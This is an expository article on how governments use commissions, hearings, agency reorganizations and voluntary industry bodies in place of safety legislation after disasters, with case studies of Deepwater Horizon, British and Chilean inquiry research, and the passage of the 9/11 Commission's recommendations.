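# Commissions, agency reorganizations and voluntary industry bodies as substitutes for legislation

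## What counts as a substitute for legislation

After a serious accident or attack, a government can ask its legislature for a new law, but often it does something else first or instead. The government appoints a commission to find out what happened, legislators hold hearings, a minister splits or renames the agency whose job was to prevent the disaster, and the industry founds a safety body or promises to do better. Each of these is a substitute for legislation when someone offers it in place of a new binding safety law, or when it ends up replacing one. Most cases are of the second kind, because officials who appoint a commission rarely say they would rather not legislate. Governments responded in some of these ways to the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the 2023 derailment of a train carrying chemicals at East Palestine, Ohio.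 Much of the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) has taken the same forms.

A commission of inquiry (in Britain, a "public inquiry") is a temporary body, formally outside the executive, that a government appoints to establish what happened and recommend changes. A hearing is a session, usually public, at which a legislative committee or investigating panel questions witnesses. It can produce testimony, embarrassment and sometimes a draft bill, but it doesn't change any rule by itself. Agency reorganization means dividing, merging, renaming or relocating a regulator, with or without changing its legal powers. An industry safety body is an organization that firms fund and run to write safety standards, pool accident data or check one another's work. Self-regulation, in which an industry sets and polices safety standards for its own members, usually happens through such a body. A voluntary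 pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise by a firm or industry; breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

The Deepwater Horizon disaster produced nearly all of these at once. On April 20, 2010, the rig was drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico when an explosion killed 11 people. It sank two days later. The Congressional Research Service report *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress* (2010) cites a federal estimate that 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before July 15, and the Associated Press describes the spill as the largest offshore one in US history.

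Within a week, on April 27, the departments of the Interior and Homeland Security convened a joint investigation, which heard more than 80 witnesses and experts over seven sessions of public hearings, according to the Interior Department's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*. On May 19 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to be split up. The agency had both collected the revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety. Two days later President Obama (2010), in *Executive Order 13543*, created a national commission on the spill. By November, House committees had held at least 33 hearings and Senate committees at least 30. With the commission's encouragement, the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, which its member companies fund.

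Members of Congress tried to legislate, and the Congressional Research Service counted more than 150 proposals with oil-spill provisions. The CLEAR Act went furthest on liability. It passed the House on July 30, 2010, and would have removed the limit on the damages an offshore operator owes after a spill. The Blowout Prevention Act, which cleared a House committee, would have required outside inspection of blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that seal a well when the crew loses control of it. It would also have made operators prove they had specific prevention and response technology before receiving a drilling permit. The Senate had comparable bills on its calendar but voted on none of them.

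Congress enacted narrower laws in 2010. One allowed larger advances from an oil-spill trust fund, another supplied $94 million for spill-related programs, and a Coast Guard authorization made more substantial changes, many of them about vessels. The Congressional Research Service's *Enacted and Proposed Oil Spill Legislation in the 112th Congress* describes two more relevant laws that the next Congress passed, a pipeline safety act and the RESTORE Act. The RESTORE Act moved a great deal of money, sending 80% of the Clean Water Act's civil and administrative penalties for the spill to restoration of the Gulf Coast, but neither law changed how anyone drills a well offshore. Bob Graham, the former senator who had co-chaired the commission, complained in April 2012 that Congress had not yet passed any legislation to make drilling safer, as National Geographic's *Oil Spill Report Card Shows a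 Need for Cramming* reported.

Drilling rules nevertheless changed a good deal, because the Interior Department already had the legal authority to change them.

### From pledge to statute

The instruments available after a disaster differ in legal force, and three questions bring out most of the difference.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Penalty for a breach | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
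| Pledge | The firms that make it, morally | None of its own; perhaps lost reputation or membership | The firm, at any time |
| Recommendation | Nobody | None | Officials can simply ignore it |
| Administrative order reorganizing an agency | The department's own staff | Internal discipline | The same official or a successor, by signature |
| Regulation under an existing statute | The companies and people within its scope | Fines, suspension of operations and whatever else the statute allows | The agency, through a new rulemaking; also the legislature or a court |
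| Statute | Everyone within its scope, agencies included | Whatever civil or criminal penalties the legislature wrote into it | The legislature, or a court on constitutional grounds |

Offshore drilling has examples of all three substitutes: commissions, agency reorganizations and voluntary industry bodies. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, had long published Recommended Practice 75, which sets out how a company should run a safety management system, including how it identifies hazards, controls changes of plan and trains its people. Companies could choose whether to adopt it in full. The National Academies report in *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) that offshore companies had not fully embraced it, and inspectors could not fine them for that.

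The presidential commission had no greater legal authority. In his order, Obama asked it for "options for consideration", allowed it to request documents but not to compel them, and set it to dissolve 60 days after its final report. The House voted in June 2010 to give the commission subpoena power, but the bill did not become law. A recommendation is arguably weaker than a pledge, because it binds nobody, while others can hold whoever made a pledge to it. But a president who accepts a recommendation can turn it into something much stronger than a pledge.

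An agency's order to a company to stop drilling binds that company because a statute backs it, but an order reorganizing the agency binds only the people who work there. According to the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), Salazar's order dividing MMS was to last until someone amended, superseded or revoked it. The department did so in July 2026, when *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged the leasing and safety bureaus again. The new order took effect on signature, left every existing offshore safety regulation in force, and yields to any law or regulation that conflicts with it, as reorganization orders generally do.

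A regulation is harder to remove. The agency must publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule, and the rule must rest on power that the legislature has already granted. The agency can then enforce the rule. The offshore safety bureau, for example, can levy penalties and suspend or cancel a company's activities. But given time, an administration can undo a regulation through the same process, without a vote in Congress. In August 2026 the Interior Department proposed to loosen its rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic waters off Alaska (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*).

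An agency can raise the limit on an offshore operator's liability to keep up with inflation, but only a statute can remove it. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 caps the damages an operator owes, though not the cost of removing the oil. In December 2014 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the leasing half of the divided regulator, raised the cap from $75 million to about $134 million, which BOEM (2014) described as the largest increase the act allowed. The bureau adjusted the cap for inflation again in 2016 and in 2023, when it rose to $167.8 million, which BOEM (2023) also described as the maximum "absent new legislation". The CLEAR Act would have removed the cap. A member of the presidential commission, writing in *Oil Spill Commission's Recommendations*, published by the environmental group NRDC, listed the cap and adequate funding for the regulator among the few things that only Congress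 could change. That is not strictly true of the cap, since the bureau can adjust it for inflation, but any increase large enough to matter after a spill of this size would require legislation.

### Where the categories overlap

The five responses are actions and the rungs are degrees of legal force, so the same response can be on different rungs in different countries. Salazar split his regulator by order, while Japan replaced its regulator by statute after Fukushima, and the United Kingdom did the same after the financial crisis. Even the American orders rest indirectly on legislation, because both cite a 1950 reorganization plan that President Truman prepared under the Reorganization Act of 1949, according to Justia's *2022 U.S. Code* (2022).

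Voluntary standards can also become binding. In October 2010, within six months of the blowout, the Interior Department issued a rule requiring every offshore operator to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). The content of the system came from Recommended Practice 75, a private document with patchy uptake. Implementation began only in November 2011, according to the National Academies. Congress had no part in the SEMS requirement, which their 2023 study calls potentially the most significant safety reform of the aftermath. The department used incorporation by reference, in which an agency names a particular edition of a private standard in its regulations. That edition then has "the force and effect of law", as the pipeline regulator explained in the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2015). Incorporation by reference is a common form of codification, the writing of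 an existing voluntary practice or administrative arrangement into binding law. The department used it again on a large scale in 2026, adding 23 industry standards to the offshore regulations and updating 40 others, according to the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026).

The regulation makes one edition of a standard compulsory, and that edition can be older than the industry's current one because the industry keeps revising the standard. The National Academies found that the safety bureau's rules often lagged behind such revisions, including those to Recommended Practice 75.

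### How to judge a substitute

Assessing a substitute for legislation means asking whether it made the activity safer and whether it made a law more or less likely. An industry body might reduce accidents and thereby weaken the case for a statute that would have reduced them further. Voluntary action that makes a stricter law less likely is called forestalling. A commission may instead make a law more likely by giving legislators a bill they would not have written themselves. Answering either question requires a comparison with what would have happened without the substitute, which no one can observe.

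The Deepwater Horizon record suggests, but does not establish, that substitutes made a law less likely. The Congressional Research Service noted in February 2012 that legislative activity on oil spills had diminished since the previous Congress. The commission, the new agencies and the new rules may have reduced the pressure for a law, but activity would also have diminished if public attention had faded on its own or the parties could not agree. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, both chambers had backed the Oil Pollution Act unanimously. The commission member who drew that contrast for the NRDC blamed the later failure on partisanship, which could explain it even if the substitutes had no effect.

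The comparison is no easier for safety, because work on the SEMS rule began before the blowout. The Federal Register's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems* shows that MMS asked for comments on such a rule in May 2006. The final version, in the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), shows that comments on a full proposal closed in September 2009, seven months before the explosion. Without the blowout, the rule would probably have been weaker or come later, perhaps much later given that the first four years had produced nothing final. The blowout accounts for the difference between that rule and the 2010 one, but the size of the difference is unknown.

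Major offshore blowouts are also rare, so a decade without one is weak evidence that a reform worked. The Deepwater Horizon disaster came 41 years after the 1969 blowout off Santa Barbara, California, which the opening speaker recalled in the House debate on the CLEAR Act (Congressional Record, 2010). Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of such a disaster is one in forty and that a reform halves it to one in eighty. The chance of ten years without a disaster is (39/40)^10, or about 78%, if the reform does nothing, and (79/80)^10, or about 88%, if it works. Ten disaster-free years are therefore only about 1.14 times as likely if the reform halved the risk as if it did nothing. Someone who began the decade thinking the two equally likely should end it about 53% confident that the reform worked. Reaching 95% confidence from disaster-free years alone would take roughly 230 of them.

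Smaller incidents happen often enough to count, but the way they were recorded changed along with the rules. An earlier National Academies committee noted in 2012 that MMS had last analyzed offshore incidents for the year 2000, so the baseline is poor. Rules issued in 2016 required operators to report failures of blowout preventers and production safety equipment to SafeOCS, a data program funded by the safety bureau. By July 2022, a voluntary branch of the program was pooling incident data from companies representing 92% of offshore production. A rise in recorded failures could therefore mean that equipment is failing more often or that people are reporting more failures. The 2023 study concluded that the bureau's incident figures were generally low and improving but could not establish how risk had changed over the decade, and that the newer indicators did not go back far enough.

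Several safety changes reached the offshore oil and gas industry in the same years, which leaves no obvious unaffected group for comparison. The Interior Department's list in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (Federal Register, 2018) includes SEMS rules in 2010 and 2013, a drilling safety rule in 2012 and a well control rule in 2016. Over the same period, API adopted or revised more than 250 safety standards, the industry formed two organizations to cap runaway wells, and Congress gave the bureau money to nearly double its inspectors in the Gulf. Operators also removed more than 1,800 idle shallow-water platforms. Having fewer old wells in service reduced injuries and minor spills, and the National Academies attribute that to economics and demand, not to safety policy.

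Ten years after the Macondo blowout, the third round of SEMS audits found that operators were making more use of their systems, but that commitment was uneven across the industry. Operators of old shallow-water wells had twice as many deficiencies as those in deep water. Such audits help show whether a company uses its management system, but they are less informative about how a crew will respond to signs of danger. At Macondo, the crew had the results of a pressure test that might have exposed the failed seal, and continued with the job.

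## Why governments appoint commissions and hold hearings after a disaster

Governments rarely have to appoint a commission. Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 allows a minister to set up an inquiry when events have caused public concern, but doesn't require it. American presidents have similar freedom, and Obama created the Deepwater Horizon commission by executive order. Congress can also create a commission by statute when a president is reluctant, as it did after September 11. Much of the research concerns Britain, where ministers have appointed enough inquiries for researchers to compare them. The puzzle is why a minister would set up an independent investigation that may criticize the government.

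### Three explanations

The most common suspicion is that ministers appoint inquiries to delay, which Westminster slang calls kicking an issue into the long grass. While an inquiry sits, a minister can decline to answer questions until it reports. By then the public may be less angry, an election may have passed and the minister may have moved to another job.

Another explanation is blame avoidance, in which officials act to reduce the blame they will receive rather than to fix the problem. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) described two ways an inquiry might help. Announcing one places the minister among the people demanding answers rather than among the possible wrongdoers. Later, if a judge clears the government, the public may believe the judge where it would not have believed a politician. Scholars call this "borrowed authority". It carries a risk, because criticism from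 a judge ought to do more damage than criticism from the opposition, so a minister who expects to be found at fault has good reason to refuse an inquiry.

Governments say they appoint commissions and hold hearings to learn from a disaster. Someone has to establish what went wrong before anyone can prevent it from happening again, and the public may not trust the department involved to investigate itself.

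Each explanation implies something about when a government appoints a commission, whom it chooses and how long the work takes.

| Explanation | When the government appoints | Who sits | When the commission reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | At the height of public attention, especially before an election | Anyone respectable enough that critics agree to wait | Late, preferably after the election |
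| Blame avoidance | When blame is likely to fall on others, or when refusing would cost more than appointing | A judge or other neutral figure, perhaps with narrow terms of reference | Speed matters little, unless the minister expects to be cleared |
| Learning | When the harm is great and the causes are unclear, whoever is to blame | People who understand the technology or service that failed | Soon enough to prevent a repetition |

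An inquiry's membership and duration are poor evidence of why a government appointed it. Serving or retired judges chaired about two-thirds of Britain's notable inquiries from 1990 to the mid-2000s, according to a parliamentary committee that Sulitzeanu-Kenan cites. That is consistent with governments borrowing the judges' authority, but judges are also good at sorting through conflicting evidence. In *What we do and do not know about public inquiries*, a review of 57 works, Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues (2025) note that British inquiries usually take several years and sometimes more than a decade. That could suit a minister who wants to delay, but also a conscientious chair who wants to hear every witness. The decision to appoint is more informative, because researchers can compare the cases in which ministers appointed an inquiry with those in which they declined to.

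### Which disasters get an inquiry

Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, made that comparison for Britain between 1984 and 2003, under Thatcher, Major and Blair. He used national newspapers to identify 620 issues that had not led to an inquiry, then compared a random sample of them with the issues that ministers did refer to one. Issues referred to an inquiry made up 6.6% of the full set, which implies that there were roughly 44 of them.

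He analyzed the decisions with a logistic regression (or logit model), which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability that ministers appoint an inquiry, the model has this general form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × blame + b₂ × media salience + b₃ × government popularity + controls

Coders ranked each issue by where the blame was falling, with private individuals, companies and local authorities in the most remote category. He measured media salience by the amount of newspaper coverage. The controls included who was prime minister, whether an election was near and whether ministers had already refused an inquiry into the same matter. Inquiries were heavily overrepresented in the sample, so he adjusted the constant b₀ to reflect their true share of 6.6%. Ranking blame involves judgment, and the coders' agreement was moderate (0.63, where 1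 is perfect) when he treated the categories as unrelated labels. It was higher when he treated them as ordered.

Short-term blame avoidance, media coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision whether to appoint an inquiry. This suggests that ministers had motives other than learning, though learning may also have played a part, since a government that only wanted to learn would have no reason to consider its popularity.

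In Chile, Carla Cisternas also found that governments' use of commissions depended on political risk. She used archives to list the expert commissions that governments appointed between 1990 and 2022, and a database of billions of media records to measure critical events. Her logit models showed that presidents used commissions more when disapproval was high and critical events were frequent, but less when events were severe or prolonged. Cisternas interprets this to mean that commissions help a government avoid blame until handing authority to experts becomes riskier than keeping it. A government that mainly wanted to learn should instead appoint more commissions after the worst events.

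The Covid-19 pandemic allows a different comparison because it struck every country at about the same time. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Covid-19 Public Enquiries around the World*, Kira Pronin described a survey of 78 democracies, only 25 of which had held a national inquiry into their own handling of the pandemic by the end of 2024. Those 25 countries held 32 inquiries: 14 public inquiries, 15 parliamentary committees and three of other kinds. Inquiries were more likely in countries that were richer, were more democratic or had stronger oversight of the executive, and less likely where executive power was centralized. These characteristics tend to occur together, and with only 25 countries having held inquiries, it is hard to know which of them matters.

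Habit seems to matter too. The Scandinavian countries, which routinely appoint commissions after crises, were the first to set up public inquiries on Covid, followed by several countries with parliaments on the British model. Canada is an exception, since it often holds public inquiries but has not appointed one on Covid. Private citizens there organized their own, as others did in India and in Mexico, where the president at the time, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, called the unofficial commission's findings "a filthy rag".

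Of the 31 inquiries with a known starting date, 24 began in the first two years of the pandemic, as did nine of the 14 public inquiries, which is some evidence that governments don't always stall. About 78% of inquiries had broad mandates, and very few had instructions to assign blame. Pronin thought most governments that volunteered for an inquiry seemed on the surface to be acting in good faith, while many others agreed only under considerable pressure.

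All three studies support the view that political risk affects whether a disaster gets an inquiry. Their findings on the seriousness of the event are less consistent. Heavy media coverage made a British inquiry more likely, while severe events made a Chilean commission less likely. The difference may be real, or it may arise because the studies measured different things, since media coverage is only loosely related to severity and Chile's expert commissions differ from British public inquiries.

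None of the three can separate motive from effect. They record what governments did and under what circumstances, and one decision can serve several purposes. A minister who appoints an inquiry during a week of bad headlines may be yielding to pressure, hoping to escape blame and sincerely curious about the cause. The minister may also be wrong to think that an inquiry will deflect blame. Politicians often choose poor defenses. Kuipers and Brändström, in *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, describe denial as the most common strategy and the least effective.

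### Whether an appointment quiets the public

If the long-grass theory is right, newspapers should lose interest in a disaster faster once ministers have appointed an inquiry. Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested this in *Scything the grass* (2007), using 40 British events from 1984 to 2003. Ministers appointed public inquiries into 18 of them. For the other 22, someone called for an inquiry in the national press but didn't get one. He left out inquiries into the conduct of an earlier government of another party, from which the minister had little to fear.

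He counted articles in two broadsheet newspapers over the eight weeks after each event, in two-week periods. Ministers had moved too quickly for him to use the simpler method of comparing coverage just before and just after an appointment. In eight of the 18 cases they announced the inquiry within a day of the event. The average delay was under four days and the longest was 15. Only five of the appointments followed public calls for an inquiry.

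Coverage fell steeply in both groups, and the difference in the rate of decline was not statistically significant (p = .229). An earlier version of the analysis had seemed to confirm the long-grass theory because events with inquiries had started with much more coverage, and heavily covered events lose coverage fastest with or without an inquiry. Across all 40 events, the correlation between initial coverage and the early drop was 0.92. The apparent effect disappeared when the comparison events had also begun with heavy coverage. This could explain why the theory is so popular, since observers who see a story fade after a minister appoints an inquiry may connect the two.

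The test was small, though, with 40 cases. Even after the matching, events with inquiries averaged 56 articles per newspaper per week in the first period, compared with about 36 for the others, and that difference was not significant either. A moderate effect on the rate of decline could easily have gone undetected. Eight weeks is also a short period to study, given the complaint that inquiries take years. Newspapers can also cover a disaster as much as before but stop asking what the government will do about it, and that change would matter most for legislation.

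Blame is easier to study by experiment, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's 2006 paper reports two experiments. In July 2004 he recruited 474 British citizens from an online panel and randomly assigned them to six groups. All six groups read a newspaper-style story about a harmful medicine that the health authorities had approved. He based the story on the arthritis drug Opren, which left the British market in 1982 after 83 deaths. He excluded people who answered factual questions about the story wrongly and weighted the remaining 399 to resemble the population in sex and voting intention.

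The first experiment tested the announcement alone. Both groups read the story, and one also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate all aspects of the affair. Respondents then rated, on ten-point scales, how responsible the minister was and whether he should resign. The announcement had no detectable effect on these ratings (p = .95) or on how much people blamed the department or the drug safety agency. Respondents in both groups held the agency most responsible, at 8.05 on average, followed by the department at 7.11 and the minister at 6.05. Sulitzeanu-Kenan took the ranking as preliminary support for another theory, that ministers can limit the blame they receive by giving formal responsibility to an agency.

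The second experiment tested whether an assessment influences people more when it comes from a judge than from a politician. Respondents read either a favorable or a critical assessment of the health department's behavior. Some read it as the conclusion of a judge's inquiry and others as a speech in Parliament, by the minister if it was favorable and by the leader of the opposition if it was critical. The wording was otherwise identical. Critical assessments led people to assign more responsibility than favorable ones did (7.69 against 6.97), but the judge's assessments moved opinion no more than the politicians' did.

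The judge did have an advantage in credibility, but only when he criticized the government. On a ten-point scale, respondents rated the credibility of the critical inquiry report at 6.22 and the favorable one at 4.13, close to the minister's speech (3.85) and the opposition leader's (3.77). Sulitzeanu-Kenan called this "conditional credibility". People seemed to decide whether the inquiry was independent after seeing whether it agreed with them.

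Several features of the experiment weaken this finding. Respondents considered the critical assessment more accurate to begin with, and a story that left more room for doubt might have produced a different result. They also saw little difference in tone between the two texts, rating them less than a point apart on a ten-point scale of how positive each text was toward the department. That could have made a real difference between judge and politician hard to detect. Even after weighting, the sample was not representative of the country.

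A real case followed much the same course. In July 2003 the Blair government appointed Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the death of David Kelly, a Ministry of Defence adviser, during a dispute over the government's case for war in Iraq. Commentators admired Hutton's independence during the hearings. His report, in January 2004, largely favored the government. In a YouGov poll, 55% of people called it a whitewash and 26% called it balanced, yet 54% still wanted another judicial inquiry, into the war itself.

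Sulitzeanu-Kenan's explanation is that people often reach a verdict early and want an inquiry to confirm it with authority. This suggests that appointing an inquiry could still gain a government time, because opponents, journalists and victims' families may agree to wait for a report they expect to vindicate them. The minister accepts the risk of criticism later. In a later synthesis, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), he concluded that independence helps make an inquiry legitimate to the public while it is investigating, but that this advantage becomes negligible once people can judge the report for themselves.

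It is therefore still unclear whether appointing a commission reduces anger. The experiment measured blame immediately after people read a story, and the newspaper study measured coverage. An angry person could blame the minister just as much as before but stop demanding action until the report arrived. Neither study was designed to detect this patience, which would help a government that wanted to avoid legislating.

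### Learning from an inquiry appointed for other reasons

An inquiry that a government appoints out of self-interest can still lead to reform. A minister who wants the public to see an inquiry as independent has to give up control over its findings, and some inquiries have used that freedom. Goodwin and colleagues cite work by Sandra Resodihardjo showing that inquiries can redefine a problem and prompt reform even when governments use them to manage a crisis. After the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor convicted of murdering 15 patients, Britain changed its rules on cremation, on doctors' access to drugs and on how doctors show that they remain fit to practice.

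Alastair Stark has made the most developed version of this argument. He compared inquiries that followed major crises in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and argued that their lessons helped governments prepare for later threats. He interviewed inquiry chairs and the lawyers who assisted them about how they drew lessons and framed recommendations. Most other research relies on the published reports, which reveal little about how an inquiry reached its conclusions. Stark thinks weak concepts and methods have distorted the study of inquiries. On his account, a researcher who shows that a minister appointed an inquiry out of self-interest has explained the appointment but has not examined what anyone learned.

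This seems logically right, and the Covid inquiries provide an example. Sweden's commission, appointed in June 2020, sharply criticized the government in its first report for failing to protect the elderly, and Pronin credits its recommendations with some changes of policy. Norway's commission thoroughly catalogued the harm that restrictions had done, including to schoolchildren's mental health and to sailors who could not leave their ships, but its proposals were vague and came with no plan for carrying them out. Both countries routinely appoint commissions, so a difference in willingness to investigate is unlikely to explain the contrast.

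One weakness of interviews with chairs and their lawyers is that people who have spent years on an inquiry are inclined to think it was worthwhile. Stark's later work also covers recommendations that failed in practice. He and his colleague Yates described inquiries as mainly advisory bodies, better at putting a subject on the policy agenda than at changing policy directly. Such an inquiry could make a law more likely by supplying the case for one, but the government would still have to take it up.

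Motives can also affect what an inquiry learns. The minister usually writes the terms of reference and picks the chair. Narrow terms can exclude a department's own decisions, and a judge trained to establish individual responsibility may pay less attention to budgets, incentives or the design of a regulator. Some of the lessons inquiries teach are harmful. According to research described by Goodwin and colleagues, Britain's repeated inquiries into killings by people with mental health problems taught social workers to practice defensively to avoid becoming the subject of the next one.

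More may be lost when governments appoint no inquiry at all. If governments are more willing to investigate when the blame lies elsewhere, the inquiries available for study come disproportionately from disasters in which the government had less to hide. Evidence that governments learned from those inquiries would not show that they learn from their most embarrassing failures. Successive British governments refused repeated calls for a public inquiry into the 1988 bombing of a passenger jet over Lockerbie. In Pronin's survey, 53 of the 78 democracies held no national inquiry into how they had handled Covid.

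### Legislative hearings

Legislators can investigate a disaster without a minister's permission, which makes hearings quicker to arrange than a commission and harder for a government to prevent. Thirteen of the 15 parliamentary committees on Covid started work in 2020 or 2021. Pronin says they started quickly because opposition parties can often launch them. In Germany, a quarter of Bundestag members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. In the US Congress, the majority party normally controls each committee's agenda, so a president whose party holds both chambers is less likely to face unwelcome hearings.

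Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Anyone who defies one risks a contempt citation and possibly prosecution, and knowingly lying to a committee is a crime. Witnesses can still refuse to incriminate themselves, and presidents can withhold material by claiming executive privilege, which often leads to a long court dispute. The committees investigating BP in 2010 had subpoena power, which the presidential commission never obtained. British select committees can also summon witnesses but have little practical means of punishing a refusal. A 1966 royal commission considered select committees unsuitable for investigating allegations of misconduct in public life and wanted to remove such matters entirely from political influence.

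A hearing can lead to a law quickly when legislators already have the votes. In September 2000, congressional committees questioned Ford and Firestone executives about tires whose treads had separated at speed, causing fatal crashes. The following month Congress passed the TREAD Act, which required manufacturers to warn the federal safety regulator early about possible defects. The testimony gave legislators a specific failure to correct, since the companies had known of problems abroad and had not reported them in the United States.

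An agency may also act after a hearing without any new law. The legislators influence its budget and can change its powers, so an official who promises a rule in public has a reason to deliver it. This works only if the agency already has the necessary authority and someone on the committee later checks whether it acted. Otherwise the hearing may produce only brief bad publicity.

Many hearings, including many of those that Congress has held on AI, have no bill attached. Political scientists call these nonlegislative hearings. In *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995), Jeffery Talbert, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued that such hearings may still contribute to a law, even one that a different committee writes. A committee can normally take up a bill only if the subject falls within its jurisdiction, but it has much more freedom in choosing subjects for hearings.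 Ambitious chairs can therefore hold hearings on an issue that belongs to another committee, hoping to claim it for themselves or push the other committee to act.

That argument describes how publicity can lead to legislation, but not how often hearings after a disaster produce it. The Deepwater Horizon hearings mostly did not, because a committee can compel witnesses to appear but cannot make the Senate take up a bill.

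## How the 9/11 Commission's recommendations became law

The 9/11 Commission, formally the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, is probably the best-known example of a commission leading to legislation. It published its report on July 22, 2004, and on December 17 President George W. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which gave the country's intelligence agencies a single head. The commission had advantages that most commissions lack, including an approaching presidential election and bereaved families who kept lobbying after the investigators had finished.

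### Creating the commission

The Bush administration at first opposed an independent commission. Officials argued that the House and Senate intelligence committees, which were already conducting a joint inquiry, could investigate without exposing secrets or distracting people fighting a war. Senators Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican, had introduced a bill to create a commission in December 2001. Lieberman's committee sent it to the full Senate in May 2002 with a report, *To Establish the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (2002), but the Senate did not vote on the idea for another four months.

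Relatives of the dead kept the proposal alive. The most prominent, four New Jersey widows whom reporters called the Jersey Girls, lobbied members of Congress, gave interviews and rallied outside the Capitol. In July the House voted 219 to 188 to add a commission to the annual intelligence bill. Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat who later became a commissioner, had proposed the amendment. On September 18 one of the widows, Kristen Breitweiser, testified at the joint inquiry's first public hearing, and two days later the White House said it would accept a commission. The Senate approved one the following week by 90 votes to 8, so the president may have accepted it only because he expected to lose the vote.

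Negotiators took until November to settle who would choose the chair and who could issue subpoenas. The US Congress's *Public Law 107-306* gave the commission ten members. None could hold government office, and no more than five could belong to the same party. The president appointed the chair, Democratic leaders appointed the vice chair, and the leaders of both parties in Congress chose the other eight. Issuing a subpoena required the agreement of the chair and vice chair or six votes, so neither party could issue one alone, but one member crossing party lines could break a tie. The House had also debated reserving seats for victims' relatives, according to the Congressional Record's *National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the U.S.* (2002), but the final law reserved none.

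Bush appointed Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as chair, and the Democrats chose George Mitchell, a former Senate majority leader. Both resigned within weeks over possible conflicts of interest, according to HISTORY.com's *9/11 Commission Report* (2011). Their replacements were Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana.

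The commission had subpoena power but still had to bargain for evidence. It subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration and the Pentagon in the autumn of 2003. The White House let only a few commissioners and staff see the president's daily intelligence briefings. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, refused to testify in public until the White House gave way at the end of March 2004. She testified on April 8. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney met the commissioners together, in private and not under oath.

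These disputes used up part of the commission's time, and the statute allowed only 18 months. Congress later raised the commission's budget from $3 million to about $15 million. After more lobbying by the families, it also extended the deadline by 60 days, which moved the report from May to July, closer to the November election.

The 9/11 Commission's five Republicans and five Democrats presented their report "without dissent", as they wrote in its preface. They had avoided personally blaming Bush or his predecessor, Bill Clinton. This made agreement easier and let both parties endorse the recommendations without admitting fault.

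### From report to statute

The report contained 41 recommendations. Its main proposal was to create a separate national intelligence director with control over the intelligence agencies' budgets. At the time, the Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA, advised the president and was supposed to manage all the other intelligence agencies, which the commission thought was too much for one person. The commission also proposed a National Counterterrorism Center, where staff from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies would pool what they knew about terrorists and plan joint operations. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) notes that before the attacks the CIA had tracked one of the future hijackers without distributing its reports about him.

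John Kerry, Bush's opponent in the election, endorsed the recommendations almost immediately. Bush backed a national intelligence director on August 2, and on August 27 he created the counterterrorism center by executive order. Creating a director with authority over other departments' money, however, required a statute. Congressional committees held hearings during their August recess. Richard Falkenrath (2005), in *9/11 Commission*, a Brookings Institution commentary, observed that the report prompted action during an election season when Washington was otherwise accomplishing little.

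Senate leaders gave the bill to the Governmental Affairs Committee, which had less to lose from a reorganization than the committees that oversaw the military and the CIA. Susan Collins, its Republican chair, and Lieberman, now its senior Democrat, wrote a bill close to the commission's proposals. The Senate passed it 96 to 2 on October 6. Two days later the House passed its own bill, which gave the intelligence director less power and included immigration and law-enforcement powers that the Senate bill lacked.

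After the election, lawmakers no longer had a deadline to hurry them. On November 20 the House Speaker, Dennis Hastert, declined to hold a vote on a compromise that would probably have passed, because two of his Republican committee chairmen opposed it. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, feared that a strong intelligence director could interfere with troops' access to the spy satellites they relied on. James Sensenbrenner of the Judiciary Committee wanted restrictions on asylum and on driver's licenses for illegal immigrants.

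The commissioners and many of the families campaigned for the compromise, although another group of relatives supported Sensenbrenner. Bush and Cheney also pressed House Republicans. Hunter accepted a clause requiring the president to ensure that the director's powers respected the legal responsibilities of department heads, including the secretary of defense. Sensenbrenner received a promise of a vote on his proposals in the next Congress, which passed many of them as the REAL ID Act of 2005. The House approved the intelligence bill by 336 to 75 on December 7, and the Senate approved it by 89 to 2 the next day.

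The new Director of National Intelligence could prepare a joint intelligence budget but move only limited sums out of an agency without its department's consent. The Pentagon kept its intelligence agencies, which received most of the intelligence budget. Congress wrote the counterterrorism center into law less than four months after Bush's order, but barred it from directing the execution of operations. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, Congress gave the center a smaller operational role than the commission had envisioned. Negotiators dropped a Senate provision to publish the total intelligence budget.

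The commission had recommended moving the CIA's paramilitary operations to the Pentagon, but the act required only that the two coordinate. Bush asked both for their views. Early in 2005 they told him they opposed the move, and Congress never enacted it.

### The report card and the 2007 act

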